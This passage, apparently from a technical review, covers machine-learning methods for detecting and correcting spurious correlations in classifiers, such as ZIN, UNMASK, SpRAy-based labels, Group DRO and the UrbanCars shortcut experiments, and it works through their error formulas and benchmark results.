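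An unusual strategy can also be valid. Suppose 20 of the melanomas lack the usual dark pigment, and the model correctly recognises them by their blood vessels. Their maps form a small cluster too. A developer who treats that cluster as a fault and removes the feature would make the model worse for patients with this rare form of melanoma.

Reviewers can avoid the first problem by examining common strategies as well. Pahde and colleagues did this by fitting prototypes to each class, and found the static noise that half the patients in one class had. Methods that extract concepts without labels are another option, but Pahde and colleagues warn that the directions they return may not include one for the spurious feature, and a person still has to inspect them. Adebayo and colleagues tried one such method, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. The segmentation isolated the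 hospital tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

A newer method for sound recordings looks for what a model's explanations have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, mask short segments of a recording to see which ones affect the prediction, and keep the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe the segments that were kept. A text model then lists descriptions that recur within a class but not in others, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

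They tested the method on classifiers trained on recordings in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the second sound was missing, which suggests that they had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of the four second sounds: laughter, male speech and female speech, which it called "speaking". It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier, trained on dogs accompanied by a clock, had not learned the shortcut, and the method listed nothing about clocks for it.

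These shortcuts were present in every training example of their class, so the method can find a dominant strategy. The search used no information about the second sound, but the researchers knew what to look for in its results. A user without that knowledge would have to investigate every odd description, such as "explosion" and "beep", which were on the list for applause from a classifier trained without laughter.

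### Two processes behind the same data

A developer who has found every feature a model uses still has to decide which are spurious. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the developer cannot do this from the training data alone. In their example, each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1 in red or green and has a label of 0 or 1. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, and its colour agrees in 85%.

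| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Two different processes could have produced these shares. Both combine equal amounts of data from two environments, such as two hospitals. In the first process, shape is the core feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, which averages 85%. In the second process, colour is the core feature and agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which averages 75%. The argument then takes four steps:

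1. A method that sees only the combined examples can learn only how often each combination of features and label occurs.
2. The two processes produce every combination equally often.
3. The core feature is shape in the first process and colour in the second.
4. The method must therefore give the same answer for both processes, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Lin and colleagues prove that this applies beyond digits. Any data from the general kind of process they study could also have come from a process with different core features.

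They also trained models on data from both processes. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

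Learning from failure gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong. Environment inference uses a model from standard training to guess the environments. It works in the first case because that model relies mainly on colour, the spurious feature. In the second case, the same procedure discards the core feature and does far worse than standard training. Just Train Twice similarly assumes that its first model relies heavily on the spurious feature.

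The argument still holds when we can inspect the trained model. Changing a digit's colour and observing the output shows whether the model relies on colour, whichever process produced the data. But the model learned from the same combined examples, so it contains no further evidence about whether colour is core. Under this argument, a method can discover that a model relies on a feature nobody suspected, but it cannot automatically determine from the data alone that this reliance is a fault.

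### Information that breaks the tie

Knowing which environment each example came from is enough in this case. A developer can then see that shape agrees with the label equally often in both environments while colour does not, or the reverse. If nobody recorded the environments, other information $Z$ about each example, such as its date or location, may help. Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments $\rho(Z)$ and looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across them. They show that, under some technical assumptions, it identifies the core features $X_c$ only if two conditions hold:

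$$H(Y\mid X_c,\rho(Z)) = H(Y\mid X_c) \quad\text{for every division } \rho,$$
$$H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z)) < H(Y\mid X_s) \quad\text{for some division } \rho.$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, and the second condition must hold for each spurious feature $X_s$. When shape is a core feature, knowing the environment as well as the shape doesn't reduce the uncertainty further. Knowing the environment as well as the colour reduces it from 0.610 to 0.595 bits, so the link between colour and label must vary across environments.

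ZIN's performance depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature, and withheld the gender labels from ZIN. With one other attribute as $Z$, the lowest test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with standard training. With seven attributes, such as age and hair colour, it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with the gender labels. Another test used satellite data to identify vegetation and other land cover. Accuracy on data from a new continent was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. The developer therefore needs some idea of how the data came about before choosing $Z$.

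An intervention can also distinguish a core feature from a spurious one. If someone recolours a digit and its correct label stays the same, colour is not a core feature. The teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation makes this kind of judgement for every altered image. A person can often make it without an experiment. For example, people know that a metal token doesn't cause pneumonia without seeing data from several hospitals. The judgement still relies on information from outside the training data, and it is less certain for a feature such as a pacemaker.

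### Proposing cues and testing them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes an automatic method for text classifiers in which a language model does part of this work. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for the word "never". The method runs this code on 5,000 examples, keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, and checks that the correlation also appears in a separate part of the data.

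To find out whether the model uses a pattern, UNMASK examines counter-evidence, meaning examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the pattern is "never" and its usual label is "contradiction", these are sentence pairs with "never" that do not contradict each other. A model that relies on the word will wrongly call many of them contradictions. Let $r_1$ be the share of the $n_1$ counter-evidence examples for which the model predicts the usual label, $r_0$ the corresponding share of $n_0$ examples without the pattern, and $r$ the share in both sets combined. The standard two-proportion test computes

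$$z=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}.$$

Suppose the model predicts "contradiction" for 30 of 200 counter-evidence pairs (15%) and for 100 of 2,000 comparable pairs without "never" (5%). Then $z$ is about 5.7, far above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Sentences with "never" may also differ in other ways, so patterns that pass this screen go through a counterfactual test. A language model rewrites each text to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier uses if the predicted probability of the usual label falls significantly and by more than a set minimum. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the correct label.

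On MultiNLI, the benchmark of sentence pairs, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation and several forms of word overlap, which correlates with one sentence following from the other. The counterfactual test confirmed nine of the patterns for the language model BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Counting correlations would have ranked that pattern as a serious shortcut, because it multiplied the odds of its usual label by about ten.

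The confirmed patterns can also define groups for mitigation. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups instead of hand-labelled ones to retrain BERT's last layer with deep feature reweighting. The table compares the results with those from simpler ways of finding patterns.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% |
| Single-word statistics | 64.8% |
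| Single-word statistics with UNMASK's statistical checks | 68.2% |
| Language model's proposals without checks | 65.1% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK's advantage over simpler searches depends on the correction method. With a different one, UNMASK's groups gave 66.0% and single-word statistics gave 69.3%.

The MultiNLI result is weaker evidence than it may seem that unsuspected shortcuts can be found. Other researchers had described the negation and word-overlap shortcuts years earlier, and Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use. These descriptions may also have been in the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns. CivilComments is a somewhat better test because UNMASK had no access to the demographic labels. Its patterns covered six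 of the eight labelled groups but missed "male" and "female".

UNMASK also can't fully separate spurious features from core ones. The researchers checked this on film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" correlate with a positive review for a legitimate reason. The counterfactual test confirmed none of the patterns it could examine there, but the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so the classifier could presumably still detect it from the remaining words. On CivilComments, the test confirmed a pattern for derogatory language, even though such language is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. Showing that a model uses a feature did not establish that the feature was spurious, as one would expect from Lin and colleagues' argument. In UNMASK, that judgement comes from the language models that propose the patterns and check the rewrites.

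Dominant shortcuts are a problem for this method too. If a pattern never occurs without its usual label, there are no counter-evidence examples to test. UNMASK's optional filter could also remove the most widespread shortcuts, because it discards patterns found in nearly all examples of a class on the assumption that they define the class. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports a method that finds and names spurious correlations from a model's weights, without counterexamples, which might help in such cases.

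Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. In one part of a benchmark for preference models, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical checks. They could not tell whether that part had no surface cues or had cues that such code couldn't express.

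## What detection must hand over and how its errors affect mitigation

Each kind of correction needs the feature in a particular form, and no form suits every feature. A short piece of code can mark every text that contains "never", and a correction can use those marks directly, as with UNMASK's patterns, but most features are harder to describe.

| Output of detection | Corrections that need it | Features it describes badly |
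|---|---|---|
| Label on each example | Balancing, Group DRO, deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Those that vary by degree, such as size or opacity |
| Mask | RRR, SPIRE | Those with no place of their own, such as brightness or a colour cast |
| Direction | P-ClArC, A-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CAFT | Those that the layer doesn't represent along a straight line, or mixes with valid features |
| Counterexample | Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Those that the generator can't change separately |

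The Berlin group computes directions from labels and masks from directions, so a wrong label can affect both the directions and the masks. The correction methods differ in how many labels they need. Group DRO needs one for every training and validation example, while DFR needs enough for a small balanced set. The ClArC methods need at least one class that includes examples both with and without the feature. CFKD needs a teacher instead of feature labels.

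Yes-or-no labels also require a cut-off for features that vary gradually. Delzer and Bender count a watermark as opaque from an opacity of about 0.5, so images whose watermarks look the same can end up in different groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) argues that such labels cannot express uncertainty, and extends Group DRO so that an example can belong to several groups with different probabilities.

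### False alarms in a rare group

Suppose a class has 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and detection flags 80 examples, of which 40 really belong to the minority. The developer then trains on flagged and unflagged examples equally often. Half of the flagged examples are minority examples, and so are 10 of the 920 unflagged ones. The minority's share of the training draws is therefore

$$\frac12\left(\frac{40}{80}+\frac{10}{920}\right)\approx 25.5\%.$$

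That is five times its original share of 5%, but only about half of the 50% that correct labels would give.

False alarms reduce this share more than misses do. If detection had flagged only 20 examples, all correctly, the share would be 51.5%, although the model would see the same 20 examples repeatedly. If it had flagged 240 examples, including all 50 minority examples, the share would be 10.4%.

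Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive the general formula for labels that are wrong at random. Let $m$ be the minority's true share of a class and $p$ the probability that an example has the wrong label for the spurious feature. The share of examples labelled as minority is then $m_p=(1-p)m+p(1-m)$, and balancing by these labels gives the minority a true share of

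$$\frac12\left(\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m_p}+\frac{p\,m}{1-m_p}\right).$$

The table shows the result for three sizes of minority.

| Minority's original share | 1% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 42% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| 12.5% | 47% | 37% | 29% | 20% |

When the label error rate equals the minority's share of the data, half of the examples flagged as minority are flagged wrongly, and balancing has only about half its intended effect. An error rate of 5% is therefore tolerable for a minority of 12.5% but serious for one of 2%.

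Stromberg and colleagues also prove, for an idealised model in which every group has the same symmetric spread of features, that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as $p$ grows. At $p=\tfrac12$ the labels carry no information, and the result matches standard training. They then tested last-layer retraining on real datasets, flipping some of the labels for the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy after cutting the groups to equal size, as in DFR. In the coloured-digits dataset, colour is the spurious feature.

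| Dataset | No labels wrong | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.3% | 83.8% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Coloured digits | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The Waterbirds results don't show that DFR tolerates wrong labels, because the researchers retrained on half of the Waterbirds validation set, in which each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water. This makes $m=\tfrac12$, so the formula gives 50% whatever the error rate. In the CelebA validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men, about 6%, so wrong labels quickly outnumber correct ones in that group as the error rate rises.

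They also tested a correction that needs no feature labels for retraining. It trains a linear classifier with a penalty strong enough to make it use mainly the spurious feature, then gives more weight to the examples that classifier gets wrong. The method reached 83.5% on CelebA, about the same as DFR with 5% of the labels wrong and better than DFR with 10% wrong. For all these methods, the researchers chose the settings using separate examples with correct labels, which a developer with noisy labels may not have.

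### A direction at the wrong angle

Errors have a different effect when the correction removes a direction. Let $u$ be the direction in which the spurious feature really changes the activations and $v$ the estimated direction, both of length one and separated by an angle $\theta$. A feature of strength $s$ adds $s\,u$ to the activations. Projecting out $v$ turns this into

$$s\,u-s\,(v^{\top}u)\,v = s\,(u-\cos\theta\;v).$$

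The remainder has a component of $s(1-\cos^2\theta)=s\sin^2\theta$ along $u$, so an error of 30 degrees leaves 25% of the spurious component and an error of 45 degrees leaves half. The remainder also has a component perpendicular to $u$, which may also affect later layers.

The same error also removes valid information. A valid feature whose direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to $v$ loses a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ of its component. Suppose the direction for a lesion's colour is at right angles to $u$, and the estimate $v$ lies between the two, 30 degrees from $u$ and 60 degrees from the colour direction. Since $\cos^2 60^\circ = 0.25$, the projection removes a quarter of the colour signal and leaves a quarter of the spurious signal.

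Errors of this size are realistic. Bareeva and colleagues computed directions from ordinary data that were about 56 and 62 degrees off, so projecting them out would leave 68% and 78% of the spurious component. The VGG-16 estimates with a cosine similarity above 0.9 would leave less than 19%. Fine-tuning the later layers after the projection may compensate for some of the damage.

Wrong labels don't necessarily change the angle. In the example with 80 flags, suppose the false alarms are a random sample of the majority. The difference of means that gives the pattern direction is then about 49% as long as the true one but points the same way. The shorter length doesn't matter because P-ClArC rescales the direction to length one. These flags could therefore still give a good direction, even though they halve the benefit of balancing.

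This no longer holds if the false alarms share some other feature. If most of them show dark skin, for instance, the direction will partly represent skin tone. Clustering is prone to such errors because it groups examples that the model treats alike. When very few examples are flagged, chance similarities among them can also shift the direction.

### Nine tests with true labels

Delzer and Bender tested how these problems affect complete corrections, using the five datasets from the 2025 CFKD study: Square, Smiling, Blond, Camelyon17 and Follicles. For all but Follicles, they built one version with two minority groups and another with only one. In the first version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of the images. In the second, the feature appears in half of one class's images and in only 2% of the other's.

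Each of these eight versions has 800 training and 200 validation images, including 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each version and on Follicles, then applied five corrections to each trained network. The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both in percent. The four methods that need labels were given the true ones.

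| Test | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two minority groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Square, one | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, two | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
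| Smiling, one | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, two | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, one | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
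| Camelyon17, one | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six tests but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On Camelyon17 with one minority group, it lowered worst-group accuracy. The altered tissue images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who couldn't determine what had gone wrong.

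The ranking comes from the group that developed CFKD. On Follicles and in the four tests with two minority groups, CFKD's average accuracies match those in the 2025 study to the decimal, so these results may come from the same runs rather than a replication.

Delzer and Bender tested DFR under unfavourable conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on held-out data, but this comparison gave every method the same data, so DFR's examples came from the training set. Except on Follicles, this left 32 images, eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining barely changed the weights. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images. The network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and average group accuracy rose by about ten points. Group DRO had a similar problem, because Delzer and Bender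 applied it to networks that had already memorised much of the data instead of training with it from the start.

### Labels from clustered attribution maps

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy gave no usable labels in four of the nine tests: Smiling with one minority group, both versions of Blond, and Camelyon17 with two minority groups. Some Camelyon17 images, all without cancer, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped these images together instead of separating the hospitals' colour casts. In Blond, SpRAy often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. The networks may have used the bar and the background as shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to test this.

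Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced good enough groups, so the researchers plotted the maps as points in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They tried many settings and knew which feature they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the labels.

The next table shows the share of examples SpRAy assigned to each minority group that had the correct feature label. The other columns give average and worst-group accuracy with SpRAy's labels.

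| Test | Correct labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two minority groups | 100%, 82% | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Square, one | 100% | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, two | 20%, 58% | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, one | 82% | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
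| Follicles | 76%, 63% | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Over these 20 comparisons, average group accuracy was 2.8 points lower with SpRAy's labels than with true labels, and worst-group accuracy was 7.0 points lower. In 19 cases, the corrected network still had a higher average group accuracy than the uncorrected one. Worst-group accuracy suffered more on Camelyon17. With true labels, all four methods raised it above the original 42.1%, but with SpRAy's labels, three of the four lowered it. In the class where half the images came from each hospital, only 71% and 65% of SpRAy's labels were correct.

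But label errors can't explain all of these differences. SpRAy's labels for Square were almost perfect, yet with one minority group, P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 63.0% to 32.2%. With two minority groups, RR-ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2%. On Smiling, Group DRO did far better with the poor labels than with the true ones. A single result from this comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a method tolerates wrong labels.

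### Choosing a model with two images per group

Much of this variation probably comes from model selection. For all four corrections that use group labels, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set, and for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC they chose it from many settings. When a minority group has two validation images, one of them changes this average by 12.5 points.

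A corrected model that classifies only 30% of a minority group correctly has a $0.3^2=9\%$ chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. The P-ClArC experiments covered 13 places in the network, two choices of class and two kinds of direction, or at least 52 combinations. If every combination gave a model this poor and their results were independent, about five would still score 100% on those two images.

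Their results show such mistakes. On Blond with one minority group, P-ClArC did best on test images when it edited the sixth layer, but best on validation images when it edited the first. On Follicles, the P-ClArC version chosen with true labels had an average group accuracy of 76.6%. Replacing its classifier-based direction with a pattern direction would have given 81.1%. This explains how SpRAy's less accurate labels could lead to a better result, 78.3%.

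Wrong labels in the validation set make these choices even less reliable. On Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the RR-ClArC version with the highest validation score reached only 57.0% on the test images, while the version ranked twelfth did about as well as the best one with true labels. The noisy labels were therefore accurate enough to compute a useful direction, but not to select the model that used it well. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's validation scores with SpRAy's labels had no meaningful relation to its test scores, although this dataset has more minority images than the others.

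Group DRO gave more consistent results, perhaps because Delzer and Bender tuned only one setting and so had fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck. For a developer with very few minority examples, a simple correction may be safer than one that can do better but needs extensive tuning.

### How much noise larger groups tolerate

Other studies varied the share of wrong group labels directly. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) corrupted between 1% and 50% of the group labels in four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. Group DRO and resampling lost accuracy once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but both still did better than standard training.

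This tolerance is plausible because their minority groups made up 12.5% of each class. By the formula above, balancing with 10% of the labels wrong would still give such a group 29% of the draws, compared with about 19% for the blond men in CelebA. Two classes and a yes-or-no feature also make four possible groups, so a group label that is wrong half the time can still carry some information, unlike a yes-or-no label with the same error rate.

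The effect of wrong group labels also depends on the type of data. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) uses group labels to condense a training set into a few synthetic images per class. When half of the group labels were wrong, a measure of how unequally the model's errors fall on different groups rose from 13.0% to 17.9% on coloured digits and from 15.7% to 38.5% on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs.

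Methods that infer the groups show similar drops in performance. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) argues that researchers have neglected the accuracy of inferred group labels, and that methods using them therefore perform significantly worse than methods using true labels. Kumar's results on Waterbirds fit this claim, with 80.8% for inferred groups and 85.8% for true groups.

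### When the class label is wrong

The label errors discussed so far concern the spurious feature. If the class label is wrong, extra weight can teach the model the wrong answer. Suppose a picture of a landbird on land has the label "waterbird". A network that relies on the background predicts "landbird", so the picture looks like a minority example, and a method such as Just Train Twice would give it extra weight. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, a class-label error rate of 5% among the majority would produce about as many false minority examples as there are real ones.

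Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that even a few wrong class labels can seriously harm most methods that identify a minority and then retrain. Their experiments don't test this, since they changed only the labels for the spurious feature.

Errors may also be more common in some groups than in others. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test in which up to 60% of the class labels in minority groups are wrong and all other labels are correct, and describes this problem as previously overlooked. At the 60% level, giving these groups more weight mostly adds weight to wrong labels. According to the paper, standard benchmarks already contain errors, including some mislabelled birds in Waterbirds.

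A small set of reliable labels can protect against errors in the rest of the data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by their effect on accuracy on a small set with group labels. When the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the other data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The researchers conclude that a developer with a limited budget should spend more of it on checking the small set. Delzer and Bender's results suggest doing the same for the validation set, where a single wrong label can change which model the developer keeps.

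### When rough detection is good enough

Noisy labels for the spurious feature can be more useful than perfect labels for a different feature. Alloula and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with pacemakers as the spurious feature. Pacemaker presence matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the images of the other. Standard training therefore made the models unequally accurate for men and women, and a developer might try to correct this by balancing the data by sex.

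That doesn't weaken the shortcut, because sampling men and women in equal numbers doesn't change the link between pacemaker and diagnosis within each sex. The other datasets had the same structure, with a second attribute in place of sex. The table gives the accuracy for the worse of the two subgroups defined by this attribute, averaged over Group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used for the correction | Lowest accuracy |
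|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% |
| Random | 69.3% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Spurious feature and class | 77.9% |
| Spurious feature and class, half the labels wrong | 74.1% |
| Spurious feature, class and second attribute | 79.2% |

Alloula and colleagues conclude that a difference in accuracy between two groups isn't enough reason to use those groups for mitigation. They advise against mitigation when a developer has no idea whether the available labels relate to the cause. If several attributes are plausible causes, they found that dividing the data more finely rarely does harm. However, the groups must be large enough to divide, and Delzer and Bender's minority groups, with eight training images, are too small.

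Some corrections don't require identifying the spurious feature. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrains the last layer on held-out data in which only the classes are balanced. On average over four datasets, this achieved 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without balancing the classes. Class-balanced retraining worked even when the held-out data had about the same imbalance between groups as the training data. A developer can therefore use it as a baseline to check whether imperfect labels for a suspected feature improve the result.

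## Whether mitigation removes the reliance or only hides or moves it

Even with accurate labels for the spurious feature, a correction can improve the score a developer monitors without fixing the model. Suppose the attribution maps of a melanoma classifier put 45% of the relevance on band-aids, and fine-tuning reduces this to 5%. The model may have stopped relying on band-aids, or it may still rely on them in a way the maps don't show. It may also have come to rely more on rulers or become less sensitive to the lesion. Changing one feature at a time distinguishes these outcomes, although several can occur together.

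| Outcome | Effect of changing the band-aid | Effect of changing the ruler | Effect of changing the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance removed | almost none | no larger than before | at least as large as before |
| Reliance moved | almost none | larger than before | may stay the same |
| Reliance hidden | still large | may stay the same | may stay the same |
| Valid features lost | almost none | may stay the same | smaller than before |

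### Cars with two shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether suppressing one shortcut strengthens another. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car onto a city or country background and adding a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training set, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

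The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost on mismatched pictures, compared with its accuracy on a mix like the training data. The second column lists the spurious features the method had training labels for.

| Method | Labels | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
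| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Equal groups | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Equal groups | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after one pass | none | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model stopped after two passes | none | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

When Group DRO had labels only for the background, the loss from a mismatched background shrank, but the loss from a mismatched object more than doubled. Labels for the object had the opposite effect.

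Just Train Twice uses no labels for either feature in training, so its result depended on when the first model stopped training. After one pass over the data, a network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. The model's errors therefore mainly reveal the background shortcut after one pass, but also reveal the object shortcut after two.

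Using labels for both features avoided this trade-off but didn't always produce a good model. Training on equal groups with both labels reduced all three losses to 6.3 points or less, but accuracy on the ordinary mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. The losses were small because the model was mediocre on every group. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 4,000 training pictures per class, so the smallest groups contain about 10 pictures each, and cutting all eight groups to that size leaves only about 80 pictures for training.

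### A wider gap without more reliance

Li and colleagues interpret the wider gaps as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers another explanation, in which the remaining shortcut keeps the same influence but the other shortcut no longer offsets it. In a simple linear model, each feature adds its strength to the score for the correct class if it matches that class and subtracts it if not, and the model is right when the total is positive. Suppose the car has a strength of 2, the background 1.5 and the object 2.5.

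| Mismatched features | No correction | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Background | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Object | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the background makes the model fail on pictures with a mismatched object, although the object's strength is still 2.5. The model had been right on these pictures only because the background outweighed the object. Even so, either correction improves the lowest score in each column. Removing the object is enough to make every group correct, because the car then outweighs the one remaining shortcut. In general, Alavi shows that a partial correction is enough in this model if the core feature is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined.

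The UrbanCars results fit this explanation fairly well. The original model lost 11.2 points of accuracy when only the object was mismatched and 69.2 when the background was mismatched too. After training on groups balanced by background, the model lost 36.4 and 35.8 points, so the background no longer mattered. Both of these losses lie between the original two, and a network whose reliance on the object hadn't changed could produce them. The results don't rule out increased reliance either, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy on groups instead of changing the object and recording the output.

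Alavi tested the explanation on a network that distinguished cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. To correct the network, Alavi retrained it on pictures in which some of these shortcuts varied at random. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where a removed shortcut had been helping and another still pointed to the wrong class.

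The effect was smaller on bird photographs with a watermark as the second shortcut. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. Alavi reports that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent check would be valuable.

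### Several shortcuts in ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the loss of accuracy on stylised pictures fell from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the gain in accuracy on cartons from adding the watermark rose from 30 to 36 points.

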